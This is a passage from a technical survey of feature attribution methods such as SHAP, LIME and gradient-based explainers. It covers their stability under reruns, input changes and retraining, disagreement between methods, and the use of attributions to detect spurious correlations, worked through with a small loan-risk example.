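The disagreement on Give Me Some Credit probably comes from the background sample, because the explainer's budget of 1,024 coalitions covers every coalition of ten features. Using 1,600 background records instead of 100 lowered the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, disagreement fell to about zero when the explainer used the whole training set as background. On German Credit, disagreement remained at 9% to 13% for the two neural networks, probably because 16 features form 65,536 coalitions and the explainer still sampled only 1,024 of them.

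Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of explanations for confident predictions (above 90% or below 10%) and uncertain ones (between 40% and 60%). Explanations were usually less stable for the uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they were sometimes less stable for the confident ones, possibly because the confident predictions' attributions are small and close together, so a little noise reorders them.

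The applicant mentioned at the start, whose two top-three lists shared no features, had a predicted risk of 94%. Over five runs, no feature ranked in that applicant's top three more than three times. This is an extreme case, since the median applicant in the same dataset had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

### Stable values that are further from the target

Cluster averages make reruns more stable but define a different game. Hwang and colleagues measured how far the results depart from attributions that use the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data version in 89% of comparisons with cluster averages, 16% with kernel thinning and 6% with random records. Choosing a method by rerun stability alone would therefore have favored cluster averages, which matched the full-data attributions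 least often.

The same problem can occur with coalitions. Of Kelodjou and colleagues' noise-free versions of KernelSHAP, the one that needs the least computation uses only the first layer of coalitions, those with just one feature present or just one absent. For each feature, it averages the effect of adding that feature first and the effect of adding it last. It then adds the same amount to every feature's attribution so that the attributions sum to the correct total.

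This version is exact for the loan model, because three features have only one layer, but it can be wrong with four. Suppose a model adds 20 points when three features are all present and ignores a fourth. The Shapley values are 6.7 for each of the three and 0 for the fourth. The first layer gives 7.5 for each of the three and −2.5 for the unused fourth on every run.

In Kelodjou and colleagues' tests, the first layer nearly reproduced the exact SHAP values on housing data, with an average $R^2$ of 0.98 or more. For a random forest on credit card data, the average was 0.02, hardly better than giving every feature the same value.

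### Changing the input slightly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure for changed inputs called the local Lipschitz estimate:

$$L(x) = \max_{0 < \lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon} \frac{\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert x' - x\rVert}$$

The instability of attributions at an input $x$ can be measured as their largest change per unit of change in the input, among inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. On artificial data with two features, LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied a lot within small neighbourhoods for a neural network.

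Other early studies looked for worst-case changes to the input. By 2019, researchers had found imperceptible changes to images that drastically altered the heat map but left the prediction the same, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar recount in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026). *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that later theoretical work linked this weakness in gradient methods to how smooth the model is. Proposed remedies include averaging gradients over noisy inputs and training smoother networks.

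Smoothness matters because attributions change faster where the model's output does, as the loan model shows. Let debt $h$ vary continuously from 0 to 1, and use the all-zero baseline. For an applicant with a missed payment, the attributions are $20 + 10h$ for the missed payment and $20h$ for debt. The attribution vector therefore changes by $\sqrt{10^2 + 20^2} = 22.4$ points per unit of debt, while the risk rises by 30. For an applicant without a missed payment, both change by 10 points per unit of debt.

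The estimate has no natural scale, because recording debt in different units changes it and halving every attribution halves it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it only to compare methods. It also suits smooth models best. At the debt threshold described earlier, the attributions jump by 22.4 points, so the estimate grows without limit as the tester tries smaller steps across the threshold. The same problem arises with decision trees, which consist entirely of such thresholds.

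### Formal guarantees

A smooth model limits how fast its marginal SHAP values can change. Suppose the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs:

1. To compute a coalition value for two inputs, the explainer splices each one with the same background records. The spliced records differ only in the known features, so the coalition value changes by at most $L$ per unit.
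2. A marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values, so it changes by at most $2L$.
3. A SHAP value is an average of marginal contributions, so it also changes by at most $2L$.

The limit can be loose. In the loan model, the output changes by at most 30 points per unit of debt, so no attribution can change by more than 60 points, but the actual changes are 10 and 20. The limit also requires the model to be smooth on the spliced records, including impossible ones.

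Few models are equally smooth everywhere, so *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) starts from the probability that a model is smooth near an input. It defines an explainer's astuteness as the probability that the explainer gives similar explanations for similar inputs, and proves lower bounds on astuteness for SHAP and other methods.

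For SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the attribution's rate of change with the input is at most $G/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the model's largest gradient and $\sigma$ is the width of the noise added to the input. Doubling the noise halves this limit but makes the attribution average over inputs further from the one being explained. Such guarantees cover only smoothness, so an attribution that is the same for every input would satisfy all of them.

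### When an attribution ought to change

When SHAP values are calculated exactly with a fixed background, they can differ between two inputs only if some coalition values differ. Coalition values come from the model's outputs, so a change in the attributions reflects a change in how the model responds to the known features.

This can happen even if the prediction doesn't change. For example, the earlier model predicts a risk of 60 if either problem is present and 10 otherwise. With the all-zero baseline, a missed payment gets an attribution of 50 points if it is the applicant's only problem. If the applicant also has high debt, the risk is still 60, but each problem gets 25 points. The change is correct, because erasing the missed payment would have lowered the risk to 10 before, but would now leave it at 60.

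A tester can check whether the model behaves differently at the two inputs by resetting features one at a time at each. If the effects of the resets differ, the explainer is not the only cause of the change in the attributions.

### A benchmark with images

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's FASS benchmark compares explanations only when the network predicts the same class before and after the image changes. They changed images by rotating them 15 degrees, shifting them 20 pixels, brightening them, adding noise or compressing them. They tested Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP (a gradient-based approximation to SHAP) on four networks and about 70,000 images from three datasets.

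Without the filter, up to 99% of the pairs would have contained explanations of different predictions. On average, the prediction stayed the same in 34.5% of cases under noise and 30.9% under rotation, but in 1% or less under each of the other three changes.

These rates probably exaggerate how often ordinary image changes alter a prediction. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not fine-tune the networks on two of the three datasets, so many predictions there may have been close to arbitrary. The published rates are also inconsistent, because the paper reports an average of 63.3% for ImageNet, but even the highest rates it lists for the five changes average only 41%. The argument for the filter doesn't depend on the exact rate.

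The table shows the average scores for the retained ImageNet pairs. The benchmark rescales rank correlations so that 0.5 means no relation, but the table shows them converted back to the usual scale, where 0 means no relation.

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
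| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method on all three datasets. One reason is that its maps typically have only 7 × 7 cells before enlargement, so averaging removes small local changes. This stability doesn't show that Grad-CAM highlights the right region.

Attributions were less stable under rotation than under noise. However, the benchmark compares heat maps pixel by pixel without first aligning them, so the score falls even when the heat map correctly follows a dog to its new position in the image. A fairer test would undo the rotation before comparing the maps.

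### The counterfactual test

*Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* (Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang, 2026) proposes a stability test for tabular data. For each record, the program DiCE generates plausible counterfactuals, which are similar records that receive a different decision. The test pools the counterfactuals from several random seeds, removes duplicates and keeps the nearest ones. It then measures how much each feature's SHAP value differs between the record and its counterfactuals, with all SHAP values calculated in log-odds against the same background data. Käsbohrer and colleagues applied the test to logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of decision tree on four datasets common in fairness research, and compared stability between groups of people.

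Counterfactual neighbours are more realistic than ones made by adding random noise, which can produce a fractional number of missed payments. But counterfactuals change the decision by definition, so the filter in FASS would exclude all these pairs. Some of the measured shift in attributions therefore correctly reflects a different prediction.

In the loan model, if the lender approves a risk of 20 or less, the approved record nearest the applicant's has high debt but no missed payment. Its marginal SHAP values are −19 for the missed payment and 6 for debt, compared with 16 and 11 for the applicant. The two shifts of 35 and 5 points look large because the risk fell by 40 and the efficiency axiom requires the attributions to fall by the same total. Debt's attribution falls by 5 points although the debt didn't change, because its interaction with the missed payment is gone.

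A larger average shift for one group of people may therefore mean only that their counterfactuals change the output more. Käsbohrer and colleagues also report each record's distance from the decision boundary, which helps check this.

### A protocol for reporting stability

If the analyst can afford every coalition and every background record, reruns give identical results and only the test with changed inputs is needed. Otherwise, a reasonable protocol is:

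1. Fix the value function, output scale, number of background records and coalition budget before looking at any results.
2. Explain each record 20 times, with new background records and new coalitions each time. If two features swap places in one run out of ten, five runs have a 59% chance of missing it and 20 runs have a 12% chance. Check that the random seed works, since Hwang and colleagues found that one setting for it did not control KernelSHAP's coalition sampling.
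3. Report each feature's mean attribution with a 95% interval. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, the interval is the mean plus or minus $0.47s$ for 20 runs and $1.24s$ for five.
4. Report the Euclidean distance between runs and how often the leading feature and the top three changed.
5. For changed inputs, use changes that occur in practice, and keep the background records and coalitions the same for both inputs. Report the share of pairs with an unchanged prediction, and compare the shifts with those between reruns.

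Twenty runs can take too long when one run over 9,000 credit records takes a day, so a lender might test a random sample of a few hundred applicants.

To decide whether one feature ranks above another, the analyst needs an interval for the difference between them. Suppose the lender uses a single run with 100 background records in the same proportions as the full data. The spread between those records gives these intervals:

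| | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 16 | 12.8 to 19.2 |
| Debt | 11 | 8.8 to 13.2 |
| Missed payment minus debt | 5 | 1.8 to 8.2 |

The third interval is entirely above zero, so the missed payment ranks first even though the first two intervals overlap. With 10 records, the third interval would run from −5.1 to 15.1, which includes zero, so the lender should report the order as undecided.

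Checking many pairs of features this way increases the risk of a false result. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) offers tests that verify the top-ranked features at a chosen error rate, and procedures that keep sampling until the set of top features is unlikely to be wrong.

No amount of sampling can rank two features whose true values are equal, so the analyst also needs to set the smallest difference that matters, $\varepsilon$. *SHAP@k* (2023) uses this margin to search for the top $k$ features. It accepts any feature whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true $k$-th value, and limits the probability of returning a wrong set to a chosen level. The analyst can use the same margin in reporting, and should report a tie if the interval for a difference lies entirely between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

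Conditional SHAP gives the missed payment and the postcode exactly 8.3 points each, so a report should list them together. Software that sorts the features will still put one first. In Hwang and colleagues' code, one routine picks the tied feature that comes first in the data, and others leave the order to a sorting function. Column order can therefore determine which of two equal reasons an applicant reads first.

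## Comparing attributions across retrained models and across methods

Retraining a model can change its attributions even if the explainer makes no errors and the new model is just as accurate. In the loan data, training could settle on either the missed payment or its copy, the postcode. The predictions for the recorded applicants are the same either way, but the applicant's exact marginal SHAP values are not:

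| Model | Missed payment | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the missed payment | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| Uses the postcode | 0 | 11 | 16 |
| Average of the two rows | 8 | 11 | 8 |

Debt ranks first in the averaged attributions, although it ranks first in neither model. Marginal SHAP is linear in the model, so the averages (8, 11 and 8) are also the exact attributions for a third model, which averages the outputs of the other two and fits the records equally well. A model that weights the first version's output by $a$ and the second's by $1-a$ has attributions of $16a$, 11 and $16(1-a)$, so debt ranks first if $a$ is between 5/16 and 11/16.

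Many different models often fit the same data well. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind whose error on the data is at most some tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of retraining the model and rerunning the explainer by changing the training seed in one experiment and the explainer's seed in another. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on their two smaller datasets, while rerunning the explainer changed them more on the two larger ones, with exceptions for some models. A likely reason is that fewer models fit a larger dataset equally well.

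### No fixed ranking fits every good model

In a preprint from May 2026, Caraker and colleagues, three independent researchers, prove that a ranking of correlated features cannot have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger.
- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP values, which concerns their total.)

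The proof for the loan model is short. A complete ranking must put either the missed payment or the postcode higher. If it puts the missed payment higher, a stable ranking keeps that order for the model that uses the postcode. But the postcode has a larger attribution in that model, so the ranking is not faithful to it. If the ranking puts the postcode higher, it is unfaithful to the other model for the same reason.

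The only assumption is that some good models rank the pair one way and some the other. This is hard to avoid if the two features are interchangeable in the data and the training algorithm has no built-in preference. Swapping the two features in a trained model then gives an equally accurate model with their attributions swapped, and training is equally likely to produce either model. Any fixed order is therefore wrong for half the models. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because this definition of stability requires one ranking to describe models that actually use different features.

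Few real features are exactly interchangeable. If two features' attributions differ by $\Delta$ on average across retrained models, and the difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the share of models that reverse the average order is roughly $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$. Correlation alone therefore doesn't make a ranking unstable. In breast cancer data, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance had a flip rate of 48%. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its flip rate was 2%.

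### The result for boosted trees

In a boosted ensemble, each tree corrects the errors that earlier trees left. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated features, it uses up much of the signal they share. If their correlation is $\rho$, only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the second feature's variance is independent of the first. Caraker and colleagues assume that this fraction determines how often the trees split on each feature, and that attributions are proportional to the number of splits. Under these assumptions, the first feature's attribution is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the second's.

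They also counted splits in trained ensembles. The ratios were much lower than the formula predicts for strong correlations:

| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

For trees with one split, a corrected formula, $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$ with $\alpha$ of about 0.6, fits much better. The correction reflects that a single yes-or-no split captures only part of a feature's signal.

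The gap between the formula and the counts limits what the preprint's machine-checked proofs can establish. Caraker and colleagues proved 305 theorems from 16 axioms in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. Lean confirms that the theorems follow from the axioms, but it can't check whether real training satisfies the axioms about trees. The impossibility proof doesn't depend on the tree axioms.

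A lasso usually drops one of the two features, which makes the ratio infinite. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Retraining a forest can still reverse the order of the two features, but their attributions then differ only slightly.

### How common unstable rankings are

To find out how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted ensembles on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. They write in the preprint's introduction that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets, but the survey didn't measure that, since the unstable pair could be anywhere in the ranking.

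The preprint also calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often fail to detect a pair whose true flip rate is just above 10%. But the count can also be too high, because by the preprint's calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. A dataset with ten such pairs would have a 54% chance of being counted as unstable if the pairs were independent. This may partly explain why 93% of datasets with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of smaller ones.

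Two tests on loans by Caraker and colleagues show how much the stability of attributions across models depends on the data. In the first, they simulated applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants refused, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the explanation came from. The second test used 32,581 real loans from Lending Club. The most strongly correlated pair of features, age and length of credit history, had a correlation of 0.86, but one feature in each correlated pair was clearly more important, so no pair was unstable.

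Sampling error in the explainer doesn't account for these changes. When Caraker and colleagues retrained neural networks on the breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 11% when they reran KernelSHAP on one fixed network with new background records.

A fixed seed can hide unstable rankings. Boosted trees trained without random sampling of records or features gave identical rankings for all 50 seeds, but the rankings varied again when each model was trained on a different 80% of the records. A lender with such a setup would not notice the instability until it retrained on new data.

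### Averaging over 25 models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, trains 25 or more models with different seeds and averages their global attributions. It reports a tie between two features if the average difference between them is small compared with its uncertainty:

$$Z = \frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{M}} < 1.96$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, and $\bar d$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the difference between the two attributions.

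In the loan model, the mean absolute marginal SHAP values are 15 for the missed payment, 10 for debt and 0 for the postcode, or 0, 10 and 15 if the model uses the postcode. Suppose that training is equally likely to settle on either:

| Models averaged | Missed payment | Debt | Postcode | Reported order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (13 use the missed payment, 12 the postcode) | 7.8 | 10 | 7.2 | All three tied |
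| 100 (50 use each) | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 | Debt first, the others tied |

With 25 models, $Z$ is at most 1.8 for any pair. With 100 models, $Z$ is 3.3 for debt against either of the others, so the procedure ranks debt first with high confidence, even though none of the 100 models ranks it first.

Averaging across models makes rankings more repeatable. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, it reduced the flip rate within groups of correlated features from 19% for single models to 4% for averages of 25. The flip rate given in the preprint's summary for averages of 25, less than 1%, is too optimistic for difficult pairs. The least stable pair in the breast cancer data still had a flip rate of 30% at that size. The reported rate falls to zero with 50 models, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50, so they probably had just one average and no second one to compare it with. Their formula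 for the required number of models gives about 120 for this pair.

### Keeping only what all good models agree on

Another approach is to make no claim about a pair unless every good model supports it. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, define feature $i$ as no more important than feature $j$ only if

$$|\phi_i(f)| \le |\phi_j(f)| \quad \text{for every model } f \text{ in the Rashomon set}$$

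They also leave out any feature whose attribution is positive in some good models and negative in others. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

Five neural networks trained on the same artificial data illustrate the difference between averaging attributions and using a partial order. The target depended on the first two features in the same way, more weakly on the third and not at all on the fourth. At a point where the first two had equal values, four networks ranked the second feature above the first. The fifth network, which was the second most accurate of the five, reversed that order. Averaging the attributions gave 4.65 for the second feature and 3.90 for the first, a difference with no basis in the data. The partial order ranks both above the third feature but not against each other, and it omits the fourth.

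Five networks are only a small sample of the Rashomon set. For some kinds of model, Laberge and colleagues can check the whole set without listing its members. They find the largest value of $|\phi_i| - |\phi_j|$ across the set. If that maximum is zero or less, feature $i$ is no more important than feature $j$ in every model in the set. For models that add up one function per feature, a short formula gives the maximum. Efficient methods also exist for random forests and for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a record's similarity to the training records.

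The test on house prices allowed models whose error was up to $200 above the best model's. For the cheapest house, the best model's attributions showed the missing garage clearly lowering the price. Some of the other good models gave the missing garage the opposite sign, so the partial order omits it. Overall quality and first-floor area remained at the top.

A partial order is more cautious than an average, and Laberge and colleagues prove that it never contradicts the average of models from the same Rashomon set. But a single odd model within the tolerance can rule out a statement, and with a high tolerance, hardly any statements remain. The house-price test was also easier than many real problems, because Laberge and colleagues had first removed features that were strongly correlated with others.

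For the two loan models, the partial order shows only that debt raises the applicant's risk. But if the missed payment and the postcode are treated as one player, the pair gets 16 points and debt gets 11 in every model that makes the same predictions on the records. The totals agree because the calculation never separates the two columns, so it runs the model only on combinations that occur in the data. Payment history therefore outranks debt in all these models, which the average of the separate attributions did not show. Caraker and colleagues also recommend reporting a total for each group of correlated features.

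### Explaining one model or learning about the data

An average over retrained models does not explain a decision made with one of them. Suppose the lender refused the applicant using the model that depends on the missed payment. The average gives his postcode 8 points, although changing the postcode would not change the risk that model predicts for him. For that decision, 16, 11 and 0 are the right marginal attributions, even if a model retrained next month would give different ones.

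The average is more useful to someone studying which features in the records predict default. They have no reason to prefer the model that happened to use the missed payment, and they need to know that the postcode would have worked equally well. The records can't show whether either feature causes default, and averaging more models doesn't change that.

Caraker and colleagues draw the same distinction and say that DASH describes what a class of models learns. For debugging a deployed model, they advise reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. Yet they recommend the averaged ranking as a defensible basis for telling applicants why a lender refused them. That advice is hard to reconcile with the distinction, because applicants are asking about the model used to decide their case.

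### Disagreement between methods

Two methods can also give different attributions for the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried about differences in the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought attribution sizes could not be compared across methods.

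Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The loan model shows how they work. If a tree splits on debt first, interventional TreeSHAP gives the applicant's features 16, 11 and 0 points, and path-dependent TreeSHAP gives them 10, 17 and 0. With $k = 2$ for the first four measures and all three features for the others, the results are:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
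| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0.5 |
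| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.67 |

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tabular data, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. For news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same image regions, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

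### Why methods disagree

Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the results to settle, or far more than earlier work recommended. A better explanation is that the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Only the second pair multiplies the gradient by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

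The same difference can reverse a sign. Take an applicant with no missed payment and low debt:

| Method | Missed payment | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP | −14 | −9 |

The positive and negative signs are both correct, because the gradient describes a change to the record and SHAP compares the record with the background data. The signs alone can't support the conclusion of one data scientist interviewed, who had seen two methods give bankruptcy opposite signs for the same refused loan and decided that the prediction deserved trust under one explanation but not the other.

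Krishna and colleagues suggest that model complexity and the number of features also contribute to disagreement. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression, perhaps because complex models are harder to approximate and their features' contributions are harder to separate. Disagreement was also stronger on datasets with more features, partly because the measures don't subtract chance agreement. On average, two random rankings share 71% of their top five when ranking seven features, but only 25% of their top 11 when ranking 44 words. The comparisons between models and datasets don't isolate either cause, because the models and datasets also differed in other ways.

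Practitioners had no settled way to choose between conflicting attributions. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the same prediction to about two dozen researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide. When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP two-thirds of the time.

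### Agreement is not proof of faithfulness

Attribution methods can agree with each other only because they share assumptions. LIME is nearly the same method as KernelSHAP, so their correlation of 0.90 on photographs is closer to one test done twice than to two independent tests. Both methods remove regions of the picture, so both will be affected if the model is unreliable on the pictures that result. Less similar methods can also agree on a misleading answer, as when Integrated Gradients and Shapley values each gave zero credit to both inputs of $(x_1 - x_2)^2$.

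Agreement also depends on the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explainers to the training objective, so that developers can control how much the explainers disagree. Agreement can increase because the model becomes closer to linear. For a linear model with an all-zero baseline, occlusion, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give each feature its coefficient times its value. A simpler model may be worth having, but its higher agreement doesn't show that the attributions for the old model were right. The paper takes no position on how well attributions explain models, and treats them as signals to use alongside other checks.

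When two attributions conflict, the first thing to check is whether they use the same value function, baseline and output scale. If they don't, the user can choose the one that fits the question. If they do, running the model on changed inputs can show which attribution better predicts its behaviour. Averaging the methods is a poor substitute. For the two versions of TreeSHAP, the average is 13 points for the missed payment and 14 for debt, which ranks debt first but describes neither how the model uses its inputs nor how the tree is structured.

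## Using attributions to find a model's faults

A faulty model can still be accurate on test data if those data contain the same misleading cues as the training data. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) used attributions to show that an accurate image classifier recognised many horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The tag was a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used.

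Researchers compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of small image patches. Both classified horses accurately. The researchers explained the classifications with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the model, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed. For the same photograph, the network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had reported it in almost a decade.

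A heat map alone doesn't prove that a model relies on the highlighted area, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

The same procedure works for other models:

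1. Compute attributions for many records.
2. Look for features with large attributions that shouldn't matter for the task.
3. Form a hypothesis about what the model does, such as "a postcode of 1 raises the risk".
4. Change only that feature and run the model again. Remove the feature from records that have it, and add it to records that don't.

The last step can also show that a suspected feature is not at fault. Conditional SHAP gives the applicant's postcode 8.3 points, which might alarm an auditor, but changing the postcode leaves the risk at 60.

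### Grouping cases by their attributions

Inspecting thousands of heat maps by eye is slow, and rare patterns are easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups records with similar attributions so that a person only needs to look at a few examples from each group.

Suppose a software error sends online applications to the version of the loan model that uses the postcode instead of the missed payment. Five people apply, all with a missed payment, high debt and a postcode of 1:

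| Applicants | Risk | Missed payment | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at a branch | 60 | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| Two online | 60 | 0 | 11 | 16 |

The marginal SHAP values reveal the error, because they are identical within each group but differ by 22.6 points between the groups. The error can't be seen from the predictions alone, since everyone has a predicted risk of 60.

SpRAy finds such groups by spectral clustering. In this example, the analyst links any two applicants whose attributions are less than 10 points apart, which produces a triangle and a separate pair. The links define a matrix called the Laplacian, $L = D - W$, where $W_{ij}$ is 1 if applicants $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each applicant's number of links. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the number of zeros equals the number of separate groups. Real groups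 usually overlap, so the lowest eigenvalues are only close to zero, and the analyst looks for a large jump between one eigenvalue and the next.

Changing the postcode to 0 would confirm the error. An online applicant's risk would fall from 60 to 20, while a branch applicant's would stay at 60.

For images, SpRAy first shrinks the heat maps to a common size, which speeds up the comparison. It found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

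SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network that had seemed sound. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of other photographs. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. They confirmed the finding by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

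*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the clustering results as a two-dimensional map. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy on pictures of the digit zero, half of them coloured red. The heat maps formed two clear clusters, one for recognition by colour and one for recognition by shape. The study points out that Lapuschkin and colleagues gave no explicit reason for choosing spectral clustering over other methods.

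Someone still has to judge whether the strategy behind each cluster is legitimate or a fault. SpRAy can also miss a fault that affects every record in the same way. If all the horse photographs had a tag in the same corner, they might form only one cluster.

### When nobody knows what to look for

The horse tag was easy to recognise as a fault once a heat map had highlighted it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help people who have no particular fault in mind. Using dog photographs and X-rays of hands and knees, they created faulty models by adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

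They confirmed each fault with a larger version of the Ferrari test. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes, then measured the share that the model moved to the class associated with the signal. They called a model faulty if this share was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

The attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, but not SHAP. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the signal, using the structural similarity index. These are the average scores for images with a tag:

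| Images and model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, model relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, model ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, model relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, model ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model didn't. For dogs, the two sets of scores were almost the same. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag and skipped the test with changed images could easily reject a sound model. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the model relied on it.

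Adebayo and colleagues simulated an engineer who doesn't know about the tag by comparing the faulty and normal models' heat maps for images without a tag. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods. They conclude that the heat maps don't reveal the fault. But they also describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ noticeably. That difference would be little help to an engineer who has only the faulty model, and the maps of two normal models trained separately might differ as much.

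They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals and others didn't. The table shows the median ratings:

| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
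|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ranking of influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. Participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had both TCAV and a warning about what kind of fault to look for. Without the warning, SmoothGrad had a statistically significant effect, but it lowered the faulty model's median rating only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Adding the warning did not change the median rating with SmoothGrad, so knowing what kind of fault to look for was not enough for participants to clearly reject the model.

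### Why knowing the suspect matters

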